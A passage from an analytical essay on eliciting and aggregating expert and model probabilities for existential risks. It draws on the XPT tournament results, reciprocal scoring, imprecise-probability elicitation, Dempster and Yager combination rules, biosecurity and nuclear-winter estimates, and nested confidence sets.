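The XPT makes it possible to apply forecasters' track records to existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

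Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
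|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Climate technology progressed more slowly than both superforecasters and experts expected, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

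The weight that experts get from the AI results depends heavily on whether the seed questions are independent. If each group were a single forecaster and the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Starting from equal weights, the experts would end with over 98% of the weight. But all four outcomes depend on how fast AI improves. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 and the experts end with about 71%. The median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Averaging these with equal weights gives 1.7%, while the weights from the 2.5 ratio give 2.2% and those from the 65 ratio give 3.0%. A decision with a threshold of 2.5% would therefore depend on which treatment is right.

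This calculation assumes that someone who predicts benchmarks well is also better at predicting extinction. The institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so they do not settle the disagreement.

An irrelevant track record can do harm under maxmin, even though weighting by it would leave the average roughly unchanged. If accuracy is unrelated to estimates of extinction, keeping only the more accurate half of the panel is like keeping half at random. If only one member puts the risk above the threshold, there is an even chance that she will be removed and the decision reversed.

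### Seeds for an event without precedent

A seed question is useful if doing well on it makes an expert more likely to do well on the target question. Cooke's method was designed for cases where both questions come from the same field and often from similar measurements. Human extinction has no earlier cases that could supply seed questions. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem as slow feedback combined with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

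For AI, the available questions cover only part of the argument. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge whether an AI system would pursue harmful goals, or whether governments would react in time. The blog Astral Codex Ten observes that XPT superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where past data were clear, and disagreed about events that had never happened. So the easiest questions to score may be the least useful for deciding between the two groups.

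The number of questions is also small. According to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. Telling very small risks apart would take far more, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued.

Seed questions are easier to defend for a step that can be observed. An expert's record on AI progress could affect her weight on the probability that highly capable AI arrives by a given date, while all experts keep equal weight on what follows. A record could also serve as a minimum standard. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. It is reasonable to ask an expert whose ranges nearly always miss the true value to reconsider them before she gives a range for extinction,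 but it is harder to justify removing her estimate because of a few missed benchmarks.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

If a question won't be resolved in time to score forecasts against the outcome, it may be possible to score them against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two independent groups and paying each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question honestly, her best strategy is to do the same.

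In their first study, they randomly assigned forecasters to this method, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. The XPT based its rewards for long-run forecasts on this method.

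The method can reward agreement on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing only her own answer. Only the 500 million answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the modelling, and if everyone who does it expects the others to reach the same answer.

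That last condition fails in just the cases where a set of priors is needed. XPT participants did a great deal of work and still disagreed. A participant who believes that the risk is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, earns most by writing 1%. She also has an incentive to leave out private information if she expects the other group not to have it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to make it less likely that only one side has a fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. But larger teams will not help if people disagree about what the fact implies.

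An analyst can ask each expert for two numbers. The first is her own probability, which enters the set of priors and does not affect her payment. The second is her prediction of the other group's median, which determines her payment. Someone who predicts her opponents well probably understands their position, so her disagreement is less likely to come from ignorance, though she may still be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and confined to the next one to five years.

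### The well-argued outlier

The Astral Codex Ten blogger put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, well above the XPT groups' estimates, and asked whether their results obliged him to change his mind. He would want Moon-landing deniers to defer to experts, and he thought it would be hypocritical to exempt himself. He also gave weight to an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament and one of those more worried about AI. McCluskey had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The blogger settled on 20% to 25%.

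The case for excluding such a person is that intelligent people can construct a persuasive argument for almost anything, and a large enough search will find such an argument for any probability. The better performance of the XPT's median also suggests that individual deviations are often noise. Admitting a mistaken outlier is especially harmful under maxmin.

Trimming removes an outlying expert without anyone reading her argument, and agreement among the other experts is poor evidence against her when they share the same training or assumptions. In 2022, a forecaster who confidently predicted an Olympiad gold medal for AI by mid-2025 would have looked like an outlier in either group, but would have been right. One selected success doesn't show that outliers are usually right, though it does show that an outcome a panel considers very unlikely can still happen.

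Giving her estimate limited weight lets the reviewers take it into account without letting it decide the result alone. Suppose the rest of the panel averages 0.5% and she says 20%. Her estimate raises the average above a threshold of 1% if she has more than about 2.6% of the weight, so the reviewers can ask whether her argument has at least a 1 in 39 chance of being right, given the other experts' objections. With a threshold of 5%, she would need 23% of the weight, and an argument that has persuaded none of the other experts will rarely deserve that much.

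## Asking experts for lower and upper probabilities

The sets of priors described so far start from one number per expert, which does not show how unsure she is of it. An analyst can instead ask her for a lower and an upper probability. But experts can easily mistake this question for a different one, and it is hard to reward them for answering it honestly.

### What the two numbers mean

Walley interprets a person's lower and upper probabilities for an event as her highest buying price and lowest selling price for a bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays $10,000 if an engineered pathogen causes a global catastrophe by 2050. If an expert would pay at most $20 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $300, her lower probability is 0.2% and her upper probability is 3%.

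A 90% interval for a physical frequency differs from a pair of lower and upper probabilities, though both are written as ranges. Suppose someone fills an urn with 100 balls after choosing the number of black ones at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. A 90% interval for the share of black balls runs from about 5% to 95%. Yet the probability that the next ball drawn is black is 50%, and someone who knows how the urn was filled has no reason to set different prices for buying and selling a bet on black.

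Experts may also forecast their own later opinions. In the adversarial collaboration, Yael expected to move from 22.9% to either 30.5% or 19.4%, depending on the results of tests of AI models by 2030. That range shows how much the results could change her credence, but she could still have an exact credence of 22.9% today. An analyst who entered 30.5% as her upper probability would therefore overstate it.

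### A question script

Bets on human extinction have an obvious defect, which is that nobody could collect the winnings. The analyst can avoid this by asking for comparisons with a random draw. After fixing the event and the date, she could ask:

1. "Imagine drawing one ball from a bag of 10,000, some of them red. What is the largest number of red balls at which you are confident that the catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing red?"
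2. "What is the smallest number of red balls at which you are confident that drawing red is at least as likely as the catastrophe?"
3. "If you had to give a single number, what would it be?"
4. "Does your answer rely on a rate, such as the number of laboratory escapes per decade? Between which two values are you 90% sure that this rate lies?"
5. "How high and how low might your answer to question 3 be in 2030, once you have seen the evidence that arrives by then?"
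6. "Could a reasonable person with your evidence hold the probability at either end of your range in questions 1 and 2?"

The first two answers, divided by 10,000, give the lower and upper probabilities. The analyst records the answers to questions 4 and 5 separately and keeps them out of the set. These two questions mainly give the expert somewhere else to put those kinds of uncertainty. If she answers no to question 6, she should narrow her range.

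For question 4, the analyst can use Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' four-step method. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, her best guess, and then her confidence that the interval contains the true value. More commonly, analysts fix the confidence level in advance and ask for a matching interval, which experts tend to make too narrow. In tests with health experts and ecologists, the four-step method reduced this overconfidence but did not remove it. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 escapes per decade, and she is 60% confident that the number lies between 6 and 18. An analyst who wants a 90% interval can increase the distance from the best guess to each bound by half, which gives 4 to 22.

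The method suits quantities that somebody could eventually measure. Nobody can measure the probability of a single unprecedented catastrophe, so there is no way to check how often experts' ranges for it contain the right value.

### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

For single probabilities, some scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report their true credences. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If her credence is 30%, she minimises her expected penalty only by reporting 30%. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

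Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no strictly proper rule exists for lower and upper probabilities if the score is a single real number. A simple case shows the difficulty. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose the analyst also allows the answer "0% to 100%", for a fixed penalty:

- If the penalty is below 0.25, a person whose credence is exactly 50% does better by claiming complete ignorance.
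- If it is above 0.25, a completely ignorant person does better by claiming to believe 50%.
- If it is exactly 0.25, neither of them has any reason to prefer the honest answer.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, extend the result slightly and conclude that philosophers cannot both judge credences by their accuracy and represent belief by a set of probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves the stronger theorem that even if a rule only has to ensure that no dishonest report scores better than the honest one, it must give every forecast the same score. In practice, experts would receive a flat fee, which rewards neither lying nor careful thought.

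*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a forecaster reports under an ordinary score depends on how she makes decisions. Under Levi's rule, which permits any option that is best under some prior in the set, she may report any probability in her set, but no other. Under maxmin, she has only one best forecast. With the Brier score, it is 50% if her range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of her range nearest to 50%. An expert with a range from 0.2% to 3% would therefore report 3%. A maxmin chooser needs only that number in Example 1, but the expert's lower probability, which can matter in Example 2, remains unknown.

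Bets have a further problem if the other party may know more than the expert. Schervish and colleagues consider a person who must announce a buying and a selling price for a ticket on an event to an opponent who already knows whether the event will happen. She can rule out a loss only by offering to buy at zero and sell at the ticket's full value, which gives a probability range of 0% to 100% whatever she believes. An expert who suspects that the analyst has inside information might therefore give a wide range to protect herself.

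### Separating belief from attitude to ambiguity

Even when people bet honestly, their choices mix belief with attitude to ambiguity, as the bets on urn B illustrated. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, explain the problem with a rule that gives weight *w* to the worst expected payoff and 1 − w to the best. Economists often find a person's probability for an event by varying the share of red balls in an urn until she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. Under this rule, that share is

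m = w × lower probability + (1 − w) × upper probability.

Suppose a bag holds only yellow and green chips, and *m* is 66% for drawing a yellow chip and 26% for drawing a green one. These answers fit both a range from 50% to 90% for yellow with w = 0.6 and a range from 65% to 75% with w = 0.9 equally well.

The confusion can affect a decision. In one of their experiments, the median *w* was 0.8. An expert with that weight and a range from 0.2% to 3% would bet on the catastrophe as if its probability were 0.76%. An analyst who took this figure as the expert's belief would reject the measure in Example 1, which has a threshold of 1%, even though maxmin favours the measure when applied to the expert's actual range.

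Abdellaoui and colleagues solve the problem by comparing the event with a draw from an ambiguous urn. If the urn holds 100 red and blue balls, at least 50 of them red and at least 10 blue, the probability of red lies between 50% and 90%. They look for an urn at which the person is indifferent between betting on a yellow chip and a red ball, and also between a green chip and a blue ball. Since she applies the same *w* to the chips and the balls, it drops out of the two equations (unless it is exactly one half), and the limits for a red ball are her lower and upper probabilities for a yellow chip. One of her choices between bets, selected at random, determines her reward, so the method does not need a strictly proper score for the range.

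They tested the method on 233 students in three experiments about coloured chips, winter temperatures and exam marks. In the chip experiment, students saw the results of earlier draws from each bag. They chose between bets for some bags and stated a range directly for others. The table gives the median width of the ranges in percentage points.

| Earlier draws | Share green | Range from bets | Stated range |
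|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 25% | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 50% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

The ranges from bets narrowed as the evidence grew, as one would expect, but the stated ranges hardly narrowed when half the draws were green. The two methods gave roughly similar results when there was little evidence, which is the more relevant case for existential risk. Abdellaoui and colleagues take this as support for using stated ranges in large surveys. But the widths of a person's ranges under the two methods were only weakly correlated (0.23), so the width of one expert's stated range is poor evidence of how much she knows.

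The betting method would be hard to use for extinction because nobody would be left to settle the bets. An urn of 100 balls is also too coarse to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.4%. An analyst could drop the payments and ask experts to make the same comparisons with a much larger urn, but nobody has shown that people can make them reliably for such small probabilities.

### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

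*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The answers give a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to one. Lohn calls *C* the belief in the catastrophe and 1 − *N* its plausibility. He gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Her triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Her belief is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star, and her plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too.

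Lohn calculates the probability as p = C/(C + N), ignoring *I*, which gives 1/3 for the die. Many triplets therefore give the same probability. An expert who says 25% might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], if her only uncertainty is about chance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if she knows almost nothing. If an analyst treats belief and plausibility as lower and upper probabilities, the first triplet gives exactly 25% and the second gives a range from 0.1% to 99.7%. A maxmin chooser would pay at most 25 for the measure in Example 1 with the first triplet, and up to 99.7 with the second.

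Lohn applies the same idea to the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups' initial medians were 0.1% and 25%. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give those probabilities while having the same belief in catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is possible in principle, but nobody asked the participants for triplets. With her triplet, the sceptic's plausibility for catastrophe would be just over 50%, so a maxmin chooser who relied on her alone would pay up to 50 to reduce a risk that she puts at 0.1%.

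The formula for *p* also gives strange results when there is no evidence against the catastrophe. An expert with [0.25, 0, 0.75] has modest evidence for it and is otherwise ignorant, but the formula gives her a probability of 100%. Asking for the probability separately, as Lohn recommends, is safer than calculating it from her triplet.

### Combining triplets

Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement that the catastrophe will happen and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement that it will not. The remaining 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29 is conflict.

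Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other entries by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The table also shows Lohn's results under two other assumptions about the same experts.

| What the experts know | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence against catastrophe, otherwise ignorant | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
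| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No ignorance, but the analyst considers each only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

With plausibility as the upper probability and a threshold of 5%, maxmin favours the measure in every row except the second. Trusting the experts less also strengthens the case for protection, because the analyst counts the part of their answers she distrusts as ignorance.

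Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's own figure, because it treats the two figures as independent pieces of evidence against catastrophe. If ten experts all said 20%, with no ignorance, the rule would give a combined probability of about one in a million, which would be absurd for a panel that had read the same arguments. Lohn restricts both rules to independent assessments and suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence. For the experts with 30% reliability, pooling gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of about 75%.

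Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined conflicting sources. The second row of the table is an example, since both experts believe the probability is at least 15%. He acknowledges that the choice between rules can produce strange results, and that experts may be worse at judging the strength of evidence than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more. His two questions are still useful for finding out why experts disagree. But before putting *C* and 1 − *N* into a set of priors, an analyst should ask each expert whether they accept these numbers as their lower and upper probabilities.

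### Union, intersection and average

When experts give ranges, the analyst can combine the ranges directly. Suppose one expert answers 0.1% to 0.8% and another 0.4% to 3%.

| Rule | Combined range | Maxmin, threshold 1% | Maxmin, threshold 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.1% to 3% | Act | Act |
| Average of the ends | 0.25% to 1.9% | Act | Decline |
| Intersection | 0.4% to 0.8% | Decline | Decline |

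The union of the experts' ranges includes every probability that some expert considers reasonable, but a single expert who answers 0% to 100% makes everyone else's answer irrelevant.

The intersection keeps only the probabilities that every expert accepts. It is justified if each range is certain to contain the right probability, for example because each expert has derived firm limits from different data. But experts on existential risk can be wrong about their limits. A third expert who answered 2% to 5% would leave no probability that all three accept, and even when the ranges overlap, adding experts can never widen the result. The analyst could end up with a narrow range because the experts disagree, when disagreement should make the set of priors wider.

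Averaging the ends corresponds to giving every expert equal weight in the theorem of Crès, Gilboa and Vieille. The average range is less sensitive to one vague answer than the union, but one such answer can still widen it a lot. If nine experts answer 0.1% to 0.8% and the tenth answers 0% to 100%, the average upper probability is 10.7%. Averaging also hides disagreement between precise experts, as Elkin objected.

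The union is therefore the best starting point, as long as the analyst checks the vague answers first. An expert who answers 0% to 100% may mean that she has no opinion, and if so, the analyst should record an abstention.

### Conflict and shared vagueness

Two precise experts who disagree can produce the same union as two experts who agree on a vague range. *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* (Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2009) gives the example of a company that asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy. In the first case, one expert says 1/4 and the other says 3/4. In the second, both say "between 1/4 and 3/4". A simple average, unlike the union, treats the first case as if both experts had said 1/2.

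Their model has one parameter for aversion to imprecision, θ, and another for aversion to conflict, α, each between 0 and 1. The decision maker first shrinks each expert's range to a fraction θ of its width, as in the model by Gajdos and colleagues. She then averages the experts, using the weights least favorable to the option she is considering, but gives neither expert more than (1 + α)/2 of the weight. When both parameters are 1, the result is maxmin over the union.

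Suppose the two answers are 0.2% and 1.6%, and the decision maker has θ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. If each expert gives one of these figures, neither expert can have more than 75% of the weight, so the upper probability is 1.25%. If both experts give the whole range, it is 0.97%, as in the earlier example with a single range. With a threshold of 1%, she acts only in the first case.

Gajdos and Vergnaud prove that, for a yes-or-no event, a single summary range can always replace the two experts' answers only if θ is at least as large as α. So if a decision maker dislikes conflict more than imprecision, an official report that merges the answers loses information she would have used. But the model describes preferences and does not show that anyone ought to treat conflict and imprecision differently. If the set is meant to represent beliefs, a difference between α and θ needs evidence to support it,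 such as a reason to think one of the disagreeing experts has made a mistake.

Experiments have produced mixed results on which kind of ambiguity people dislike more. According to Gajdos and Vergnaud, Laure Cabantous found in 2007 that professional actuaries preferred shared imprecision to conflict, as Michael Smithson had found with students. But Cabantous and colleagues later found no clear difference.

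Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found the opposite for a small risk of loss. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris what sure loss would be as bad as a possible loss of €1,000. All the choices were hypothetical. When two experts both put the probability of the loss at 10%, the average answer was €146. It rose to €221 when both experts said "0% to 20%", but fell to €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%. In a second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, the shared range again made people more cautious than its midpoint would justify, but the disagreement between experts did not.

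Baillon and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. They think the students moved towards the view of the expert who said 0% because she seemed sure that there was no danger. If they are right, an expert can gain influence by hiding her doubts, and a policymaker who reads a list of conflicting estimates may be too easily reassured by the zeros. An analyst can reduce both problems by asking everyone who answers 0% or 100% for a range.

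She should also publish each expert's range alongside the union, so that readers can tell disagreement from shared vagueness. Experts who give narrow but different ranges may be able to reduce the gap by exchanging reasons. If they all give the same wide range, new evidence is more likely to help than further discussion.

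## Using several models in place of several experts

A model can replace an expert in the construction if it gives a probability for the event. The analyst takes one probability from each model, then either forms the convex hull or keeps only the models she finds credible. The arithmetic is the same as for a panel of experts, but a model's output is not yet anyone's belief. An expert who answers 1% can allow for errors in her reasoning, whereas a model's 1% assumes that its inputs and equations are right. If the set is to contain reasonable beliefs, as Nehring proposes, the analyst should include an output only if a reasonable person could adopt it as her own credence.

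### Three estimates of existential biological risk

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways and describes the estimates as rough guesses at the order of magnitude.

One estimate comes from a survey rather than a model. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

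The laboratory estimate covers research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A risk assessment by Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% probability per year that an accident in such research in the US would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the US. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives 0.00016% to 0.008% per century.

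The power-law estimates extrapolate from past attacks and wars. Under a power law, the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is proportional to x^(−a). For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, *a* is about 0.5, so about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is 0.014% per century. For wars, *a* is 0.41, and about one war in 10,000 would kill that many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a war begins every two years, that biological weapons would cause a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives a risk of 0.005% per century.

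The highest figure, 2%, is 12,500 times the lowest, 0.00016%. Much of this gap arises because the estimates cover different events. The laboratory estimate leaves out weapons programmes and the power-law estimates leave out accidents, while the survey asked about both. Adding the laboratory and power-law estimates gives at most 0.014% + 0.005% + 0.008% = 0.027%, which counts some deliberate misuse twice. The survey's figure is still about 75 times as high.

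The lower end of the total depends on how often deadly attacks occur. The power law for terrorism starts from attacks that kill at least one person, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. With one deadly attack every 42 years, the terrorism figure falls to about 0.0003%, and the total could be as low as 0.0055%.

These details can change a decision. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $250 billion over a century and cut existential risk by 1%. If future benefits are discounted by 1% a year, each life-year saved costs $110,000 using the terrorism figure and $310,000 using the war figure. Both are above the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. But better health systems would protect against both dangers, and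 adding the two risks lowers the cost to about $81,000. Correcting the rate of deadly attacks then raises it to about $290,000.

The remaining gap between the survey and the other estimates comes largely from guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure of one pandemic in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If it were one in 40, the upper laboratory estimate would also be 2%. They intended their estimates to be conservative, and say the estimates omit the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Someone who accepted this would adopt a credence higher than 0.0055%.

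With the 1% threshold from Example 1, maxmin favours protection if and only if the set includes the survey. The decision therefore depends on a median opinion from a conference, the source that involves the least modelling of the three.

### Disagreement about nuclear winter

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and damage harvests for years. Scientists disagree about how nuclear war would affect the climate (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the research. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), follows the effects of a war from the use of weapons through fire, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society.

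The models have to make uncertain assumptions at each stage:

- **Fire.** Nobody knows well how much material in modern cities would burn, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. A blast can put out flames, but it can also start new fires.
- **Soot.** The amount of smoke varies between studies with their assumptions about fuel and fire. Its effect also depends on the uncertain ratio of black carbon to organic carbon, which influences how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises.
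- **Cooling.** Rain and settling remove smoke fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Beyond a certain thickness, additional smoke may have little further effect on sunlight.

These models estimate soot or cooling for a given war, so the analyst still needs the probability of that war and the probability that the cooling would cause a catastrophe. She should also convert each model's result into a probability before combining the results. Suppose that one model estimates that the war would put 40 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, another estimates 2 million, and a catastrophe requires 30 million. If the war has a 10% chance of happening, the first model gives a 10% probability of catastrophe and the second gives 0%, so the set of priors runs from 0% to 10%. Averaging the soot estimates first would give 21 million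 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so the analyst would miss the risk implied by the first model.

The review does not provide the numbers for a real calculation of this kind. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to their outcomes, but it proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Some assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, while the committee thinks they would more likely use about half.

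The National Academies also recommend projects to compare the models systematically. If research groups ran their models on the same war, an analyst could tell how much of the difference in results comes from the physics. But the set of priors would still need judgments about human behaviour. The committee concludes that uncertainty is relatively large both for fire and emissions and for the effects on society, and that it accumulates from one stage to the next.

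### Models of AI catastrophe

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* lists near-misses, power laws and empirical trends as ways to estimate risks that have no long-run frequencies. Its example of a trend, progress in AI, can help predict when AI will reach a given level of ability, but it does not show whether people will lose control of AI or what would happen if they did. Fitting a power law would require a record of smaller disasters of the same kind, and AI has none comparable to the two-century record of wars.

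Models of AI catastrophe therefore rest largely on judgment. Suppose that three trend models put the probability of rapid progress at 10%, 40% and 80%. The LEAP medians for the risk are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and weighting them by these probabilities gives total risks of 2.8%, 5.2% and 8.4%. All three totals use the same two judgments about what AI would do, so they are not fully separate sources, and no trend model could produce a total outside the range from 2% to 10%. Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps leading to an AI catastrophe also use credences for most of those steps.

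### Why the spread of models does not bound the uncertainty

Researchers build models where they have data, funding and a method, and an analyst uses the ones she can find, so her collection is not a random sample of all the reasonable models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their three estimates on a conference survey, an existing risk assessment, and statistics on deaths in attacks and wars. The estimates might have covered a very different range if other data had been available.

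A large collection of models can also contain only a few independent ideas. Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg's *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes 13 hurricane models from the company Risk Management Solutions. Twelve of them are combinations of three modelling choices, such as whether to include sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans. The same problem arises with climate models from different institutes. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* explains that agreement between these models is a sign of robustness only if the models are sufficiently independent. As with experts who share the same training, duplicates don't change the hull, but the hull doesn't protect against a shared mistake.

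According to Roussos and colleagues, some climate scientists regard the range of their models' results as only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because further exploration would probably widen that range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) partly allows for this by assigning the central 90% of certain model results a probability of at least 66%, rather than 90%.

An analyst can make a similar allowance for a mechanism that all her models omit. Let *m* be the probability from a model, ε the probability that the models have missed whatever decides the outcome, and *q* the probability of catastrophe if they have. Then

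p = (1 − ε)m + εq.

*m* is at most 0.027% for the sum of the laboratory and power-law estimates. If ε and *q* are both 10%, the total is 1.02%, just above the threshold in Example 1. Almost all of this total comes from ε and *q*. No model in the collection can supply either value, so the analyst has to ask experts what the models leave out and how much it matters.

### Nested sets ordered by confidence

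The construction so far gives the same set of priors for every decision. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, argues that the set should depend on how much is at stake. He imagines a governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the probability of fumes reaching the fields is at most 1 in 100,000, and he approves the factory. He then receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize, whose pollen would reach the fields with the same probability. The benefits and possible harm are a thousand times greater, and the governor no longer trusts the estimate enough to rely on it.

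Maxmin with a fixed set cannot produce this pattern, because multiplying all the gains and losses by a thousand does not change which option has the higher worst expected value. Hill's urn version shows how varying the set can produce it. The governor knows for certain that at most 1% of the balls are red, and his advisers estimate that at most 1 in 100,000 are. One bet wins $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. He accepts this bet if he trusts his advisers, because its worst expected value is then $9,989.90. The other bet has stakes a thousand times larger, so it wins $10 million or loses $1 billion. He refuses this one if he relies only on what he knows for certain, because its worst expected value is then −$100,000.

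Hill represents the governor's beliefs by a family of nested sets, each contained in the next. The smallest set supports precise claims, but the governor holds them with little confidence. A larger set supports only vaguer claims, in which he has more confidence. A function *D*, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a larger set to a decision with higher stakes. With maxmin, the value of an option *f* becomes

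V(f) = min over P in D(f) of E_P[u(f)].

Roussos and colleagues apply this to an insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. They invent ten models, which give probabilities from 0.61% to 0.92%. The model with the best predictive score gives 0.70%. They start with that model and add the others in order of score. The insurer then sorts the resulting intervals into three levels of confidence. The price must cover the expected payout plus $5,000 for the cost of capital.

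| Confidence | Interval | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.68% to 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High | 0.61% to 0.91% | $5,910 |

The insurer considers the stakes moderately high and chooses medium confidence. A weighted average of the models would give a price of $5,720. Some insurers distrust such averages and raise them by an arbitrary factor. Doubling this one would give $6,440.

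### Nested sets for biological risk

For extinction, the analyst has no predictive scores to order the models by. She could start with the estimates based on laboratory research, attacks and wars because their inputs are easier to check, then add the survey, and finally allow for mechanisms the models omit. The limits of the last set in the table are illustrative judgments.

| Confidence | What the set includes | Interval per century | Maxmin, threshold 1% | Maxmin, threshold 5% |
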